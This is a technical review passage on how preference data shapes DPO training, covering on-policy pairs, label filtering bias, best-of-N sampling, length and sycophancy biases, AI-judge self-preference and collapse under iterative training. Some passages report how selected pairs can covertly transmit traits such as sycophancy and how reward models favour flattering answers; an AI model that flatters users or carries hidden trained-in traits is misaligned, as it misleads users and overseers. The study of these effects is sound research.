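Changing the rejected response moved the score by 3 points, and changing the chosen response moved it by 11. A better chosen response also widens the gap in quality between the two, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. Better chosen responses added 7 to 9 points when the gap stayed roughly constant, while a wider gap added only about 1 point when the chosen responses were identical.

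Pan and colleagues explain this with the earlier formula for independently drawn chosen and rejected responses, in which DPO reweights the reference policy by [p₊/p₋]^(1/β). If two sets of rejected responses differ only where chosen responses are rare, they lead to similar policies. Pan and colleagues also claim that the quality of the chosen responses limits DPO's performance. This is true in the case they describe, where β = 1, the rejected responses come from the reference policy and the optimal policy equals p₊. But at a smaller β, DPO exaggerates the ratio, and the policy's responses can be much better or much worse than the chosen ones.

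Another experiment kept the chosen responses fixed and drew each rejected response from the model as it trained. The win rate was 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. So most of the gain in this setting came from imitating the chosen responses rather than from comparing them with rejected ones. This result was predicted from an approximation of the gradient that holds when the implicit reward differences are small.

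With a starting score of 12.7%, the model had a lot to learn by imitation. In *CROCO*, Zhang, Basirat and Elliott (2026) studied the opposite case, in which every response comes from the model being trained. For each of 20,000 prompts in each of seven languages, EuroLLM-9B or the smaller aya-3B wrote 64 responses. A reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring response became the chosen one. The rejected response was the one with the score closest to two standard deviations below the average.

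Across the seven languages, supervised fine-tuning on the best responses left EuroLLM-9B's average score on structured tasks almost unchanged and lowered aya-3B's by 7.4 points. DPO raised EuroLLM-9B's score by 0.4 points and left aya-3B's about level. With Qwen3.6 as the judge, the DPO models beat the originals on open-ended prompts in all seven languages. Fine-tuning used a learning rate 40 times DPO's, which could account for some of the drop in aya-3B's score. Still, the comparison suggests a way to reconcile the findings. The quality of the chosen responses may matter most when they are better than what the model already writes, while the contrast with rejected responses may matter more when the model has little new to imitate.

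### On-policy and off-policy pairs

Preference pairs are on-policy if their responses come from the model being trained and off-policy if they come from elsewhere. On-policy data should reduce the coverage problem because it includes the kind of response the model is likely to produce. Early evidence favoured on-policy data, and *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) recommends comparing a model's own responses even if they are not the best available.

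Xu and colleagues found something similar for safety. They started from a version of Llama 2 7B whose fine-tuning data differed from the preference data. DPO brought its rate of safe answers to only 55.4%. The rate was 71.8% when they fine-tuned the model on safe responses from the preference dataset before DPO, and 86.7% when that fine-tuned model then learned from its own responses, labelled by a reward model. PPO reached over 99%. The first step also added good examples and the second also replaced the labels, so coverage was not the only thing that changed.

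DPO made a 34-billion-parameter Code Llama worse at competitive programming, even with on-policy pairs. The model solved 15.2% of the test problems before DPO. After offline DPO, it solved none and produced many meaningless fragments of code. It solved 3.2% after iterative DPO on its own programs and 22.4% after PPO.

Kim and colleagues replaced only the chosen responses. They sampled new responses from Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, the same model as in Pan's experiments, and used the one that a reward model scored highest as the chosen response. The resulting policy beat one trained on the original UltraFeedback pairs in 52.7% of comparisons. This gain is small, and selecting responses by reward may explain it just as well as changing their source does.

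The next table compares off-policy and on-policy data in more recent experiments. For Qwen2.5-7B, the on-policy labels came from a reward model, whereas the off-policy labels came with the dataset.

| Source | Model and data | Measure | Off-policy | On-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT, UltraFeedback, with 0% or 10% on-policy data | Length-controlled win rate | 34.5% | 39.4% |
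| Zhang and colleagues | EuroLLM-9B, responses from aya-3B or from itself | Average change on structured tasks, in points | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, HH-RLHF | Win rate against the model before DPO | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, UltraFeedback | Length-controlled win rate | 68.7% | 69.3% |

Pan and colleagues used the model's own outputs as rejected responses. The largest gain, 4.9 points, came from adding a 10% share of this on-policy data to a good dataset. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain, and when the chosen responses were poor, a 10% share added only 1.9 points. On-policy rejected responses teach the model to avoid mistakes it makes, but they can't supply good answers missing from the chosen responses.

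Zhang and colleagues conclude that the source of the data matters more than its quality, but their figures support this less strongly than the paper suggests. The averages in the table differ by only about 0.2 points, and off-policy data did better in Danish and Italian. The off-policy responses also came from a smaller model with lower scores, so the experiment did not hold quality constant.

The results from He and colleagues suggest that labels are another cause of the disagreement. On HH-RLHF, on-policy training lowered the win rates of DPO, IPO and SimPO (a variant without a reference policy), as judged by GPT-5.2, but raised their average scores from a separate reward model. The on-policy versions were trained on a reward model's labels for new responses, so they could pick up its errors. On UltraFeedback, on-policy training improved DPO by less than a point and the other two methods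 by about 2 points. Several of these differences are within the noise. For online DPO on HH-RLHF, the standard deviation over three runs was 1.8 points.

Yu, Hong and colleagues (2026) show more clearly, in *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards*, that how responses are labelled can matter more than where they come from. They trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images, on pairs of its own responses. Training on pairs chosen by outcome alone lowered its average score on three benchmarks from 81.1 to 75.8, while training on pairs chosen with a checklist written for each question raised it to 82.7. Both datasets were on-policy, so training a model on its own responses does not protect it from crude judgements of which response is better.

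Most of the conflict over on-policy data comes from treating the switch to it as a single change. Using the model's own responses improves coverage, but it can also lower the quality of the chosen responses and replace human labels with a reward model's. The overall effect depends on how good the old data were, how much they differed from the model's own output, and how reliable the new labels are.

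### When the source of the data is unknown

Developers who cannot collect new responses can instead make training more cautious about responses the data barely covers. Barla and colleagues describe the goal in terms of two coefficients. The *single-policy* coefficient depends on how well the data cover one good policy with which we want to compete:

C* = average over prompts of Σ_y π*(y | x)² / π_data(y | x).

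Here π* is the good policy and π_data is the distribution that produced the responses. The *all-policy* coefficient is the largest value of the same expression over all policies. If π* always produces a response that makes up 10% of the data, C* is 10. A response that makes up 0.001% of the data raises the all-policy coefficient to at least 100,000, even if no sensible policy would produce it. DPO's guarantees depend on the all-policy coefficient.

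Earlier variants of DPO depend only on the single-policy coefficient, but they require knowledge of π_data or of a policy that π_data covers well. UltraFeedback's responses come from a pool of models that includes proprietary ones, so the probabilities of those responses are unavailable. Barla and colleagues propose Pessimistic Ensemble based Preference Optimization (PEPO), which doesn't need these probabilities.

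1. Split the preference pairs into L equal parts.
2. Train a separate policy on each part with a slightly modified DPO loss that asks for a smaller reward gap when labels are few. Each policy is a small set of added weights on the same base model.
3. For each response, take the lowest probability that any of the L policies gives it, after a correction for each policy's overall scale on that prompt.
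4. Rescale these minimum values so that they sum to one.

Suppose one policy gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 10% and 40%, and another gives them 60%, 35% and 5%. Ignoring the scale correction, the smaller of the two probabilities for each response is 50%, 10% and 5%, which rescale to 77%, 15% and 8%. A gains because both policies give it a high probability, while C stays rare because the second policy gives it a low one. One can sample from the combined policy by drawing a response from either policy and accepting it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that policy's probability for the response. A faster version combines the policies token by token.

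On AlpacaEval 2, the faster version of PEPO beat the original Llama model in 76.1% of comparisons, while two earlier cautious methods beat it in 70.7% and 69.7%. For Mistral-7B, the corresponding figures were 87.2%, 82.8% and 72.4%. All three methods used UltraFeedback for training, and each figure is from the method's best epoch. With further training, PEPO's win rate levelled off, whereas DPO's declined. Two or three policies were enough, and the 7-billion-parameter models got worse with more than two because each policy had less data.

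The proof covers only a finite table of prompts and responses with no shared weights, and its error bound grows with the number of possible responses, so the bound is too large to be useful for text of realistic length. The method also relies on disagreement between policies to detect poor coverage, but policies that start from the same base model may extrapolate in the same wrong direction, and taking the minimum would not correct this. Using several policies also slows generation. PEPO can only be the last stage of training, because the combined policies are not a single set of weights that a developer can train further.

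## Selected pairs and biased labels

Developers discard many of the pairs they collect, including ties, close calls and pairs whose label a second judge disputes. They also often score several responses but pair only the best with the worst. Like sampling, these choices affect how often each pair appears in training, but they can also change the share of labels that favours each response in the pair. When that happens, DPO learns the wrong scores even if the data are unlimited and annotators' preferences follow Bradley-Terry exactly.

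### How selection changes the odds

Suppose a fraction p of annotators prefer response A to response B. Developers keep a label for A with probability k(A) and a label for B with probability k(B). Among the labels they keep,

odds of A over B = [p / (1 − p)] × [k(A) / k(B)].

If developers choose pairs for reasons unrelated to the label, such as prompt length, k(A) equals k(B) and the odds stay correct. Only the frequency of each pair changes, which makes no difference under Bradley-Terry. If their choice depends on which response won, the odds are wrong by a factor of k(A)/k(B), and collecting more pairs in the same way will not correct them.

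For example, suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B, so the true odds in favor of A are 1.5. A judge model also ranks A higher, and developers keep labels that agree with the judge twice as often as labels that don't. The odds rise to 3, so 75% of annotators appear to prefer A. If the judge ranks B higher instead, the odds fall to 0.75, and DPO fits a majority preference for B. If developers discard every label that disagrees with the judge, the remaining labels all match the judge's, and the annotators affect only how often each pair appears.

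This kind of filter can also break the fit to Bradley-Terry. In the running example, the odds are 3 to 1 for A over B, 2 to 1 for B over C, and 6 to 1 for A over C. If the judge ranks the responses in the same order, the filter doubles these odds to 6, 4 and 12, but Bradley-Terry would now require 6 × 4 = 24 for A over C. The learned scores then depend on the sampling distribution, which they did not with the original preferences.

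If a filter looks only at the chosen response, the remaining data still fit the Bradley-Terry model, but with a different reward. When developers keep each pair with probability g(chosen), DPO learns the true reward plus log g. Suppose they randomly drop half of the pairs whose chosen response mentions a certain topic. The learned reward for responses on that topic falls by log 2, or about 0.69. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy's odds of writing one of them rather than another response fall by a factor of 2^10, or about 1,000. Developers who want to remove a topic may welcome this, but a filter that is biased by accident has the same effect.

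Selecting pairs can even give a model a trait that nobody reading the pairs would notice. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, study cases in which selecting pairs from an existing dataset, without changing any labels, passes a hidden preference to a model trained with DPO. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a selection of 25,000 pairs from 740,000 that transmits sycophancy, and presents a method that can detect the trait from the selected data.

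### Filtering by agreement, margin and difficulty

The table applies the formula to common filters, again for a pair on which 60% of annotators prefer A.

| Labels that developers keep | Odds of A over B | Apparent preference for A |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5 | 60% |
| Those on which two annotators agree | 2.3 | 69% |
| Those on which three annotators agree | 3.4 | 77% |
| Those left after ties, if annotators declare a tie below a threshold (ν = 3) | 1.8 | 65% |

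If a dataset keeps only labels on which two annotators agree, and each prefers A to B with probability p, then a label for A is kept with probability p and a label for B with probability 1 − p. This squares the odds of A over B. The log-odds therefore double for every pair, so preferences that followed Bradley-Terry still do, with reward differences twice as large. For DPO, this has the same effect as halving β.

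The filter also removes close pairs more often than easy ones. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), two people labelled the same 204 comparisons. They agreed on 55% of those an AI judge found hardest and 82% of those where the judge was most confident. Requiring agreement would therefore have discarded 45% of the hardest pairs and 18% of the easiest.

Agreement between annotators does not show that they are right. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that annotators who work under the same conditions may share a bias, which checks on agreement cannot remove. The formula suggests that requiring agreement can even strengthen the bias. For instance, if tired annotators all lean towards the answer that is easier to read, requiring two of them to agree doubles that lean in log-odds, along with every other influence on their choice.

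Whether filtering by margin biases the labels depends on where the margin comes from. If humans supply the labels and a separate judge measures how far apart the responses are, developers can drop close pairs without distorting the odds, provided they ignore the labels when filtering. In many pipelines, however, one set of scores determines both the label and the margin. LLM-jp, for example, requires the best response to lead the worst by at least 2 points out of 10. If the scores are noisy, a large lead for the better response is more likely than an equally large lead for the worse one, so the filter exaggerates the preference. With logistic noise in the score difference and a minimum lead of m, the result is identical to discarding ties under the Rao-Kupper threshold model, with ν = e^m. As m grows, the odds that the better response is labeled as preferred approach the square of their original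 value, so a 60% preference approaches 69%.

Dropping ties therefore distorts the odds if ties come from a threshold, but not if they follow Davidson's model. *AGORA* (2026), a method for combining the verdicts of several AI judges, assumes neither. It adds an optional tie threshold to the Bradley-Terry likelihood and tests whether the threshold helps on the 20% of verdicts held out from fitting.

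Close pairs still warrant different treatment. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) notes that either outcome of a close comparison fits Bradley-Terry almost equally well, whereas a win for the much worse response is strong evidence of a judging error. AI judges are also most sensitive to response order when the pair is close. Removing disputed labels only from very unequal pairs would therefore remove mostly mistakes, while removing them from close pairs would remove many honest minority votes.

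Some developers deliberately keep the difficult pairs. In *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) use an existing DPO model to compute the implicit reward of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, then train on the 10% of pairs with the smallest values. Because they rank by the signed difference rather than its absolute value, they first select the pairs where the existing model scores the rejected response highest relative to the chosen one, not the pairs where the two scores are closest. If the model scores the rejected response higher in more than 10% of all pairs, it does so in every pair they keep. This is quite likely, because reward models often score the rejected response higher in 20 to 30% of the pairs in open datasets.

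The selected pairs gave good results, even though such data might be expected to be full of labelling errors. On AlpacaEval 2, they gave length-controlled win rates between 17.9% and 20.6% across four datasets, compared with 17.8% to 18.7% for the full datasets. A random 10% did almost as well, at 16.6% to 19.6%, and the model had started from only 2.6%, so most of the gain evidently did not depend on the choice of pairs. This fits Pan and colleagues' finding that a weak starting model learns mainly by imitating the chosen responses. Results were more mixed when Qi and colleagues trained reward models, which cannot benefit from imitation in this way. On the Skywork dataset, accuracy on reasoning comparisons was 61% with the selected pairs and 84% with all the pairs.

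### The best and worst of several responses

Many developers sample N responses to each prompt, choose the best, and reject either the worst or a random one from the rest. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what reward a model learns from such pairs. They assume that every response has a true reward, without ties, and that the judge always identifies the best response.

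Let F(y) be the probability that a random response from the sampling distribution μ is no better than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it is strictly worse. The best of N draws is y if all N are no better than y but not all of them are strictly worse, which happens with probability

F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N.

If developers draw the rejected response separately from μ, the chosen and rejected responses are independent, and the learned reward is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, as in the earlier theorem. When each individual response is rare, this is approximately

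(N − 1) log F(y) + constant.

If the rejected response is instead the worst of N separate draws, the reward is approximately (N − 1) log [F(y) / (1 − F(y))]. Both rewards rank responses correctly, but they depend only on a response's percentile, so they don't measure how much better one response is than another. The next table shows the preference DPO would learn between a response at the 90th percentile and one at the 50th.

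| N | Rejected response drawn at random | Rejected response is the worst of N |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 90% |
| 4 | 85% | 99.9% |
| 8 | 98% | Over 99.99% |

These numbers would be the same whether the two responses differed by a misplaced comma or a dangerous error. They would change if developers sampled from a different model, because that would change the percentiles.

When μ is the reference policy and the rejected response is a separate random draw, DPO's optimum is the distribution of the best of 1 + (N − 1)/β draws. With N = 4 and β = 0.1, training on the best of four draws gives a policy whose responses are distributed like the best of 31. This helps if the judge is reliable, but otherwise the policy comes to favour whatever the judge overrates.

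In practice, both responses in a pair usually come from the same pool of N, as in the LLM-jp and binarised UltraFeedback data. With a perfect judge, the better of any two responses then always wins, so every preference is unanimous and DPO has no finite optimum. Pukdee and colleagues prove that when rewards are bounded, the fitted reward approaches the one for separate draws as N grows. The error falls roughly as 1/(N − 1) when the rejected response is random, and exponentially when it is the worst in the pool. Both results are averages over the pairs in the data, so they give little information about pairs of middling responses, which are rare when N is large.

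A large N makes each label more reliable evidence about the ranking, but it concentrates the comparisons on the extremes. In a simulation with 131,072 pairs, a reward model trained with N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than one trained with N = 8, while with few pairs a larger N was better. On UltraFeedback prompts with responses from Llama 3.1 8B, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required twice as many generated responses. A smaller N did not overtake a larger one in that experiment. Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when labels are expensive and a small N when they are cheap.

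They also recommend choosing μ so that many responses fall between the ones a developer most needs to tell apart, because this puts those ones further apart in percentile. On safety data, reward models became more accurate when low-scoring responses were more common in the pool and less accurate when high-scoring responses were more common. These experiments measured the ranking accuracy of reward models and did not train policies.

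The least realistic assumption is that the judge is perfect. If quality and the judge's errors are both normally distributed and equally variable, on average half of the top-scored response's apparent lead over a typical response is error. Some methods for personalising models have no external judge and label responses by the model's own ratio of policy to reference probability. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, object that pairing the highest ratio with the lowest often gives pairs that are trivial to tell apart, and that the ratio need not reflect what the user wants.

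### Pairs from a strong and a weak model

*DCRM* (2025) describes a common type of preference dataset in which the chosen response always comes from a stronger model than the rejected one. A model trained with DPO on such pairs, as on Olmo 3's, in effect learns to recognise which model wrote a response.

Suppose the strong model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the weak one in 30%, and the models are otherwise identical. The learned odds favouring a response with bullet points over one without are then (0.8/0.3) ÷ (0.2/0.7), or about nine to one, whether or not bullet points help the reader. Adding more prompts makes this estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

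Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, describe the same problem in terms of prediction. If the two models show a feature with probabilities p₁ and p₂, someone who sees only that feature can guess the chosen response with accuracy

1/2 + |p₁ − p₂| / 2,

which is 75% in the example. They add that a feature can look harmless in the dataset as a whole because it favours the strong model on mathematics and the weak one on code. The model being trained sees the prompt, so it can learn both patterns.

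To measure the effect, researchers took the prompts from a dataset built for OLMo 2 1B, in which an AI judge had ranked responses from many models, and generated new responses with just one larger and one smaller model. The chosen response was the longer one in 82% of pairs from Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 0.6B, compared with 55% in the original dataset. Pairs from OLMo 2 models had no such length bias, but other features revealed which model wrote each response. On answers to school mathematics problems, a simple classifier using only formatting, such as bold text and hash marks, scored 83% for one model pair and 100% for another. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a randomly selected chosen response above a randomly selected rejected one.

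DPO on the original data raised OLMo 2 1B's average benchmark score by 4.8 points, while DPO on the single-pair datasets lowered it by 0.14 points on average. During training, models separated chosen from rejected responses much more successfully in the single-pair data, but this did not improve their answers. The evidence that the formatting differences caused the poor results is indirect, because Curci and colleagues did not remove them and retrain. They did test a more varied dataset, drawing chosen and rejected responses from nine models of different strengths, still without a judge. This improved on the average single-pair dataset for three of four trained models. For Gemma 2 2B, the gain from DPO rose from 0.8 to 2.0 points. Results remained well below those with judged data.

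Olmo 3 nevertheless used a strong-against-weak dataset to train its reasoning model and found it useful alongside judged pairs. The models that Curci and colleagues trained were older and had at most 8 billion parameters, so the method may work better for stronger models, which have less to gain from superficial imitation. Combining both kinds of pair may also have helped Olmo 3.

A similar mechanism could explain why human-written refusals worked badly as chosen responses in the *Index SLM Technical Report*. The rejected responses came from the model, so human authorship predicted the label perfectly. After the switch to refusals that the model wrote, authorship no longer predicted the label.

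### Labels that follow the wrong feature

A feature such as length can predict the chosen response for two reasons. Annotators may like long answers for their own sake, or they may judge only quality, but the better answers in the sample happen to be longer.

If annotators reward a feature itself, such as length, confident wording or neat formatting, more data won't correct the bias. Suppose their labels follow Bradley-Terry exactly with reward r + w, where r is the reward developers care about and w is a bonus for the feature. The labels then pass the triangle test and lead to the same policy whatever the sampling distribution, but DPO learns r + w instead of r.

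If the bias comes from the choice of pairs, the labels are correct, and enough comparisons between short good answers and long bad ones would separate length from quality. Without such pairs, training cannot distinguish whether responses were preferred for their length or their quality. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) tests an extreme case by training Qwen3 8B on 8,000 multiple-choice questions. The chosen response was always the correct letter, but each prompt also contained a cue marking that letter. When the cue later pointed to a wrong letter, the model gave that letter the highest score 81% of the time after DPO with β = 0.05, and 62% with β = 0.1.

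Biases in preference data are often mild, but a small β magnifies them. Given two equally good responses, suppose 56% of annotators prefer the one with a certain feature. The odds are then 1.27 to one. At β = 0.1, DPO raises these odds to the tenth power, or about 11 to one, so a policy that showed the feature half of the time before training shows it 92% of the time afterward.

Length is the best-documented case. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on human preferences. In HH-RLHF, chosen responses averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. In a dataset of forum summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. After DPO, the model's responses were about twice as long as those in the data. Lower values of β gave longer responses, which is consistent with the calculation above.

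The labels may not be the only cause. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that the DPO loss is itself sensitive to length because a response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Poor coverage could also contribute, since the doubled responses are well outside the range of lengths that annotators compared.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is harder to measure than length because agreeing with a user is often right. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare the responses in 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, including truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. A model that predicted the human choices from these features was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter preference model. All else equal, a single feature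 changed a response's probability of winning by up to about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest, and annotators also rewarded truthfulness.

This analysis did not separate deserved agreement from flattery. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates them for three datasets. An AI grader decided whether each user's claim was valid and rated how much each response agreed with it. The table shows how often the preferred response agreed more with the claim than the other response did, minus how often it agreed less, in percentage points.

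| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Overall, the preference for agreement is weak, and in all three datasets the two responses were most often equally agreeable. In HH-RLHF, much of this preference concerns claims that deserve agreement. Chatbot Arena is more troubling, because its voters favoured agreement most strongly when the user was morally in the wrong. Their preference was also twice as strong when the stakes were high as when they were low.

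The datasets differ in who the annotators were and what they had to do. HH-RLHF's annotators were crowdworkers, who chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request. Chatbot Arena's were members of the public voting on conversations they had started themselves, so those who preferred agreement often preferred responses that agreed with their own views. Community Alignment's were recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that more representative annotators may be less inclined to reward undeserved agreement. This is plausible, but the datasets also contain different prompts and responses, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of recruitment. A proper test would give the same pairs to all three groups.

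Rewarding agreement with users who are right can still cause trouble if a model learns that agreement in general earns reward. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) used public reward models to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each of many prompts that contained a user's mistaken or biased suggestion. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, so a policy trained on these models' labels would learn to flatter in some situations but not others.

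### AI judges

When an AI judge labels the pairs, its preferences replace those of the annotators. A judge may favour models from its own family, but this is difficult to show because those models' responses may simply be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) addresses this by having different judges rate the same responses, with four model families each serving as both judge and author. How strongly a judge preferred its own family to the others mainly reflected the quality of that family's responses. With quality held fixed, the families with better responses no longer appeared more biased, but judges still preferred their own family on average, by 0.067 on the paper's scale (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084). When developers draw responses from many models and use one judge, models from the judge's family therefore win somewhat more often than they should.

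A judge's instructions can also introduce bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for well-meaning values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that might lead a judge to reward agreement. They trained Llama 3.2 3B by reinforcement learning with judges told either to emphasise or to suppress one of these values. After 1,000 steps, the rate of undeserved agreement was about 3 percentage points higher when the judge emphasised the value than when it suppressed it. They had selected the values for this effect, and some randomly chosen values raised the rate while others lowered it, so the result shows that a rubric can cause sycophancy but not that a typical one does.

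### Corrections for a single feature

If developers know which feature is at fault, they can build it into the loss. Park and colleagues subtract a penalty of α per token from the reward in the RLHF objective. Repeating the derivation of DPO gives the loss

−log σ(r̂(chosen) − r̂(rejected) + α · [length of chosen − length of rejected]),

where r̂ is the implicit reward. When the longer response wins, the added term accounts for part of its victory, and the policy has less to learn from the pair. When the shorter response wins, the policy has more to learn. If annotators' bonus for length is exactly α per token, the optimal policy is the one DPO would have learned from unbiased labels.

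The penalty kept responses close to their length before DPO. At the same β, it did not significantly change win rates, even though the judge, GPT-4, was known to favour long answers. Without the penalty, responses stayed short only with a high β, which also limited what the model could learn. Models with a low β and the penalty wrote responses of the same length as models with a high β alone, but their win rates were higher by almost 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* instead changes how the loss computes the likelihood of long responses, and reports responses 10 to 40% shorter with better performance.

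Preference labels alone cannot determine the right α, because they do not show whether a long response was preferred for its length or its content. A single α also applies the same correction to every prompt, although extra length may be padding in a greeting but necessary in a proof. Correcting for length also leaves other features uncorrected. Curci and colleagues used a length-normalised loss throughout, and the single-pair datasets still gave poor results.

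Reweighting the training pairs can address several features of style at once. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, note that the longer response is chosen in 56 to 63% of pairs across open datasets. They trained a reward model from Gemma 2 9B and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that includes each response in three styles, from short and plain to long and formatted. The better response has the richer style in Easy comparisons, the same style as the worse response in Normal ones, and the plainer style in Hard ones. They estimated how increasing each training pair's weight would change the model's loss on each kind of comparison. They then solved for weights that should make the model better on Hard comparisons and worse on Easy ones, and retrained it with those weights.

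| Comparisons | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| Normal | 70.6% | 69.1% |
| Hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

Before the correction, the model did worse than chance when style favored the worse response. The correction reduced the accuracy gap between Easy and Hard comparisons from 45 points to 17. Accuracy did not improve on Normal comparisons, where style gives no clue, so the correction reduced the model's reliance on style without improving its ability to assess content. The model's score fell slightly on RewardBench 2, which is a useful independent check because RM-Bench supplied the targets for the new weights.

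The weights computed for the 9-billion-parameter model also worked for Gemma 2 models with 2 and 27 billion parameters, and partly for Llama 3.1 8B, which suggests that they reflect properties of the pairs, not just of one network. However, the weights also made the reward model much worse at recognising good answers to harmless questions that sound unsafe. Wang and colleagues traced most of this to a small class of training pairs. A more detailed set of targets, with each subject area treated separately, improved Hard accuracy by 10.2 points and overall accuracy by 1.7, but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3 points. The method should in principle carry over to DPO, which uses the same loss as reward models, but these experiments did not include training a policy.

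## Training in rounds on the model's own responses

Many developers run preference training in several rounds. In *iterative DPO*, the current model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge labels them, and DPO trains the model on the resulting pairs. The updated model then writes the responses for the next round. Since the judge compares responses the model tends to write, the effects of sampling can build up over the rounds.

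The judge may be a person, a reward model or a program that checks answers. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), the model judges its own responses and also generates new prompts. Developers can start generating responses with the new model after a full pass over the data or much sooner. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) treats this timing as a scale, from offline DPO, where the starting model generates all the responses, to online DPO, where the latest model generates each batch. Developers also choose whether to keep the original reference policy or replace it with a recent model.

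### Three controls

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* describes this process with a formula for a single prompt. The formula assumes unlimited labels, exact training and a policy that can represent any distribution, and it has three controls.

- λ is the on-policy share. In round t, responses come from μ_t = λπ_t + (1 − λ)π₀, where π_t is the current policy and π₀ is a fixed source.
- α is the degree to which the reference policy follows the current one. The reference for round t is proportional to π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α), so α = 0 keeps the original and α = 1 replaces it every round.
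- β is the penalty strength. The paper uses the same letter for its inverse, so the formulas below differ from the printed ones.

For IPO, one round gives

π_{t+1} ∝ π_t^α · π_ref^(1−α) · exp(Pμ_t / β),

where Pμ_t is the list of average win rates against μ_t. For DPO, the reward that DPO fits to pairs from μ_t takes the place of Pμ_t.

### Collapse onto one response

If preferences follow Bradley-Terry, DPO learns the same reward r in every round, and λ makes no difference. Starting from the reference policy, the result after t rounds is

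log π = log π_ref + (1 + α + α² + … + α^(t−1)) · r/β + constant.

With α = 1, t rounds are equivalent to one round with a penalty of β/t. With a smaller α, the policy approaches the optimum for a penalty of β(1 − α). The table shows how often the policy writes response A in the example where A, B and C have strengths in the ratio 6 : 2 : 1, with β = 1 and a uniform original reference policy.

| Rounds | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 | α = 1 |
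|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 67% | 79% | 86% | 88% |
| 5 | 67% | 87% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| 10 | 67% | 88% | 99.9% | 99.998% |

A quarter of annotators prefer B to A, but with α = 1 the policy eventually stops producing B. A more varied original reference policy only delays this, because the reward term keeps growing while the reference term stays the same.

*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* proves a similar result for IPO and DPO when preferences satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, even if they don't follow Bradley-Terry. The proof also assumes that no two responses do equally well against every opponent. With α = 1, the top response's probability tends to one. With α below 1, other responses keep some probability, which can become arbitrarily small as β(1 − α) shrinks.

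The paper's bound for IPO also contains a factor of λ, and the paper concludes from this that on-policy sampling speeds up the collapse. The factor appears to be a mistake, because the update rule divides all of Pμ_t by β, with no further λ, and the DPO version of the bound has no such factor. In the paper's simulations, raising λ left the final policies slightly more varied on average.

### Preferences that keep the policy moving

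When preferences do not follow Bradley-Terry, the reward DPO learns in the next round depends on which responses the current policy writes. Suppose a policy writes response y almost every time and all pairs are sampled from it. Nearly every comparison between different responses then includes y, and DPO sets the difference between each response's reward and y's to the log-odds that the response beats y. So any response that most annotators prefer to y gets a higher reward than y. With a small β and a fixed uniform reference policy, the next policy concentrates on whichever response beats y most often.

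Training in rounds can correct a sampling bias. In the example with one short answer and two long ones, a policy trained by DPO with β = 0.1 and equal shares writes the correct long answer 81% of the time after one round. It almost never writes the long answer with the mistake, so the next round mostly compares the short answer with the correct long one. Since 60% of annotators prefer the short answer, the policy writes it 98% of the time after the second round and settles at about 97%. The majority's favourite is again the most common answer, but the 40% who want a long answer rarely get one.

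A preference cycle has no such favourite. Suppose response 1 beats response 2, 2 beats 3, and 3 beats 1, each with probability 2/3, and the settings are the same as before. If the policy starts by generating the three responses 34%, 33% and 33% of the time, it generates response 1 about 99% of the time after four rounds. Because response 3 beats response 1, the next round shifts the policy to response 3, which it then generates 99.9% of the time. The following round shifts it to response 2, and the one after that returns it to response 1. The policy repeats this sequence indefinitely, although annotators' preferences never change and every round fits its data exactly.

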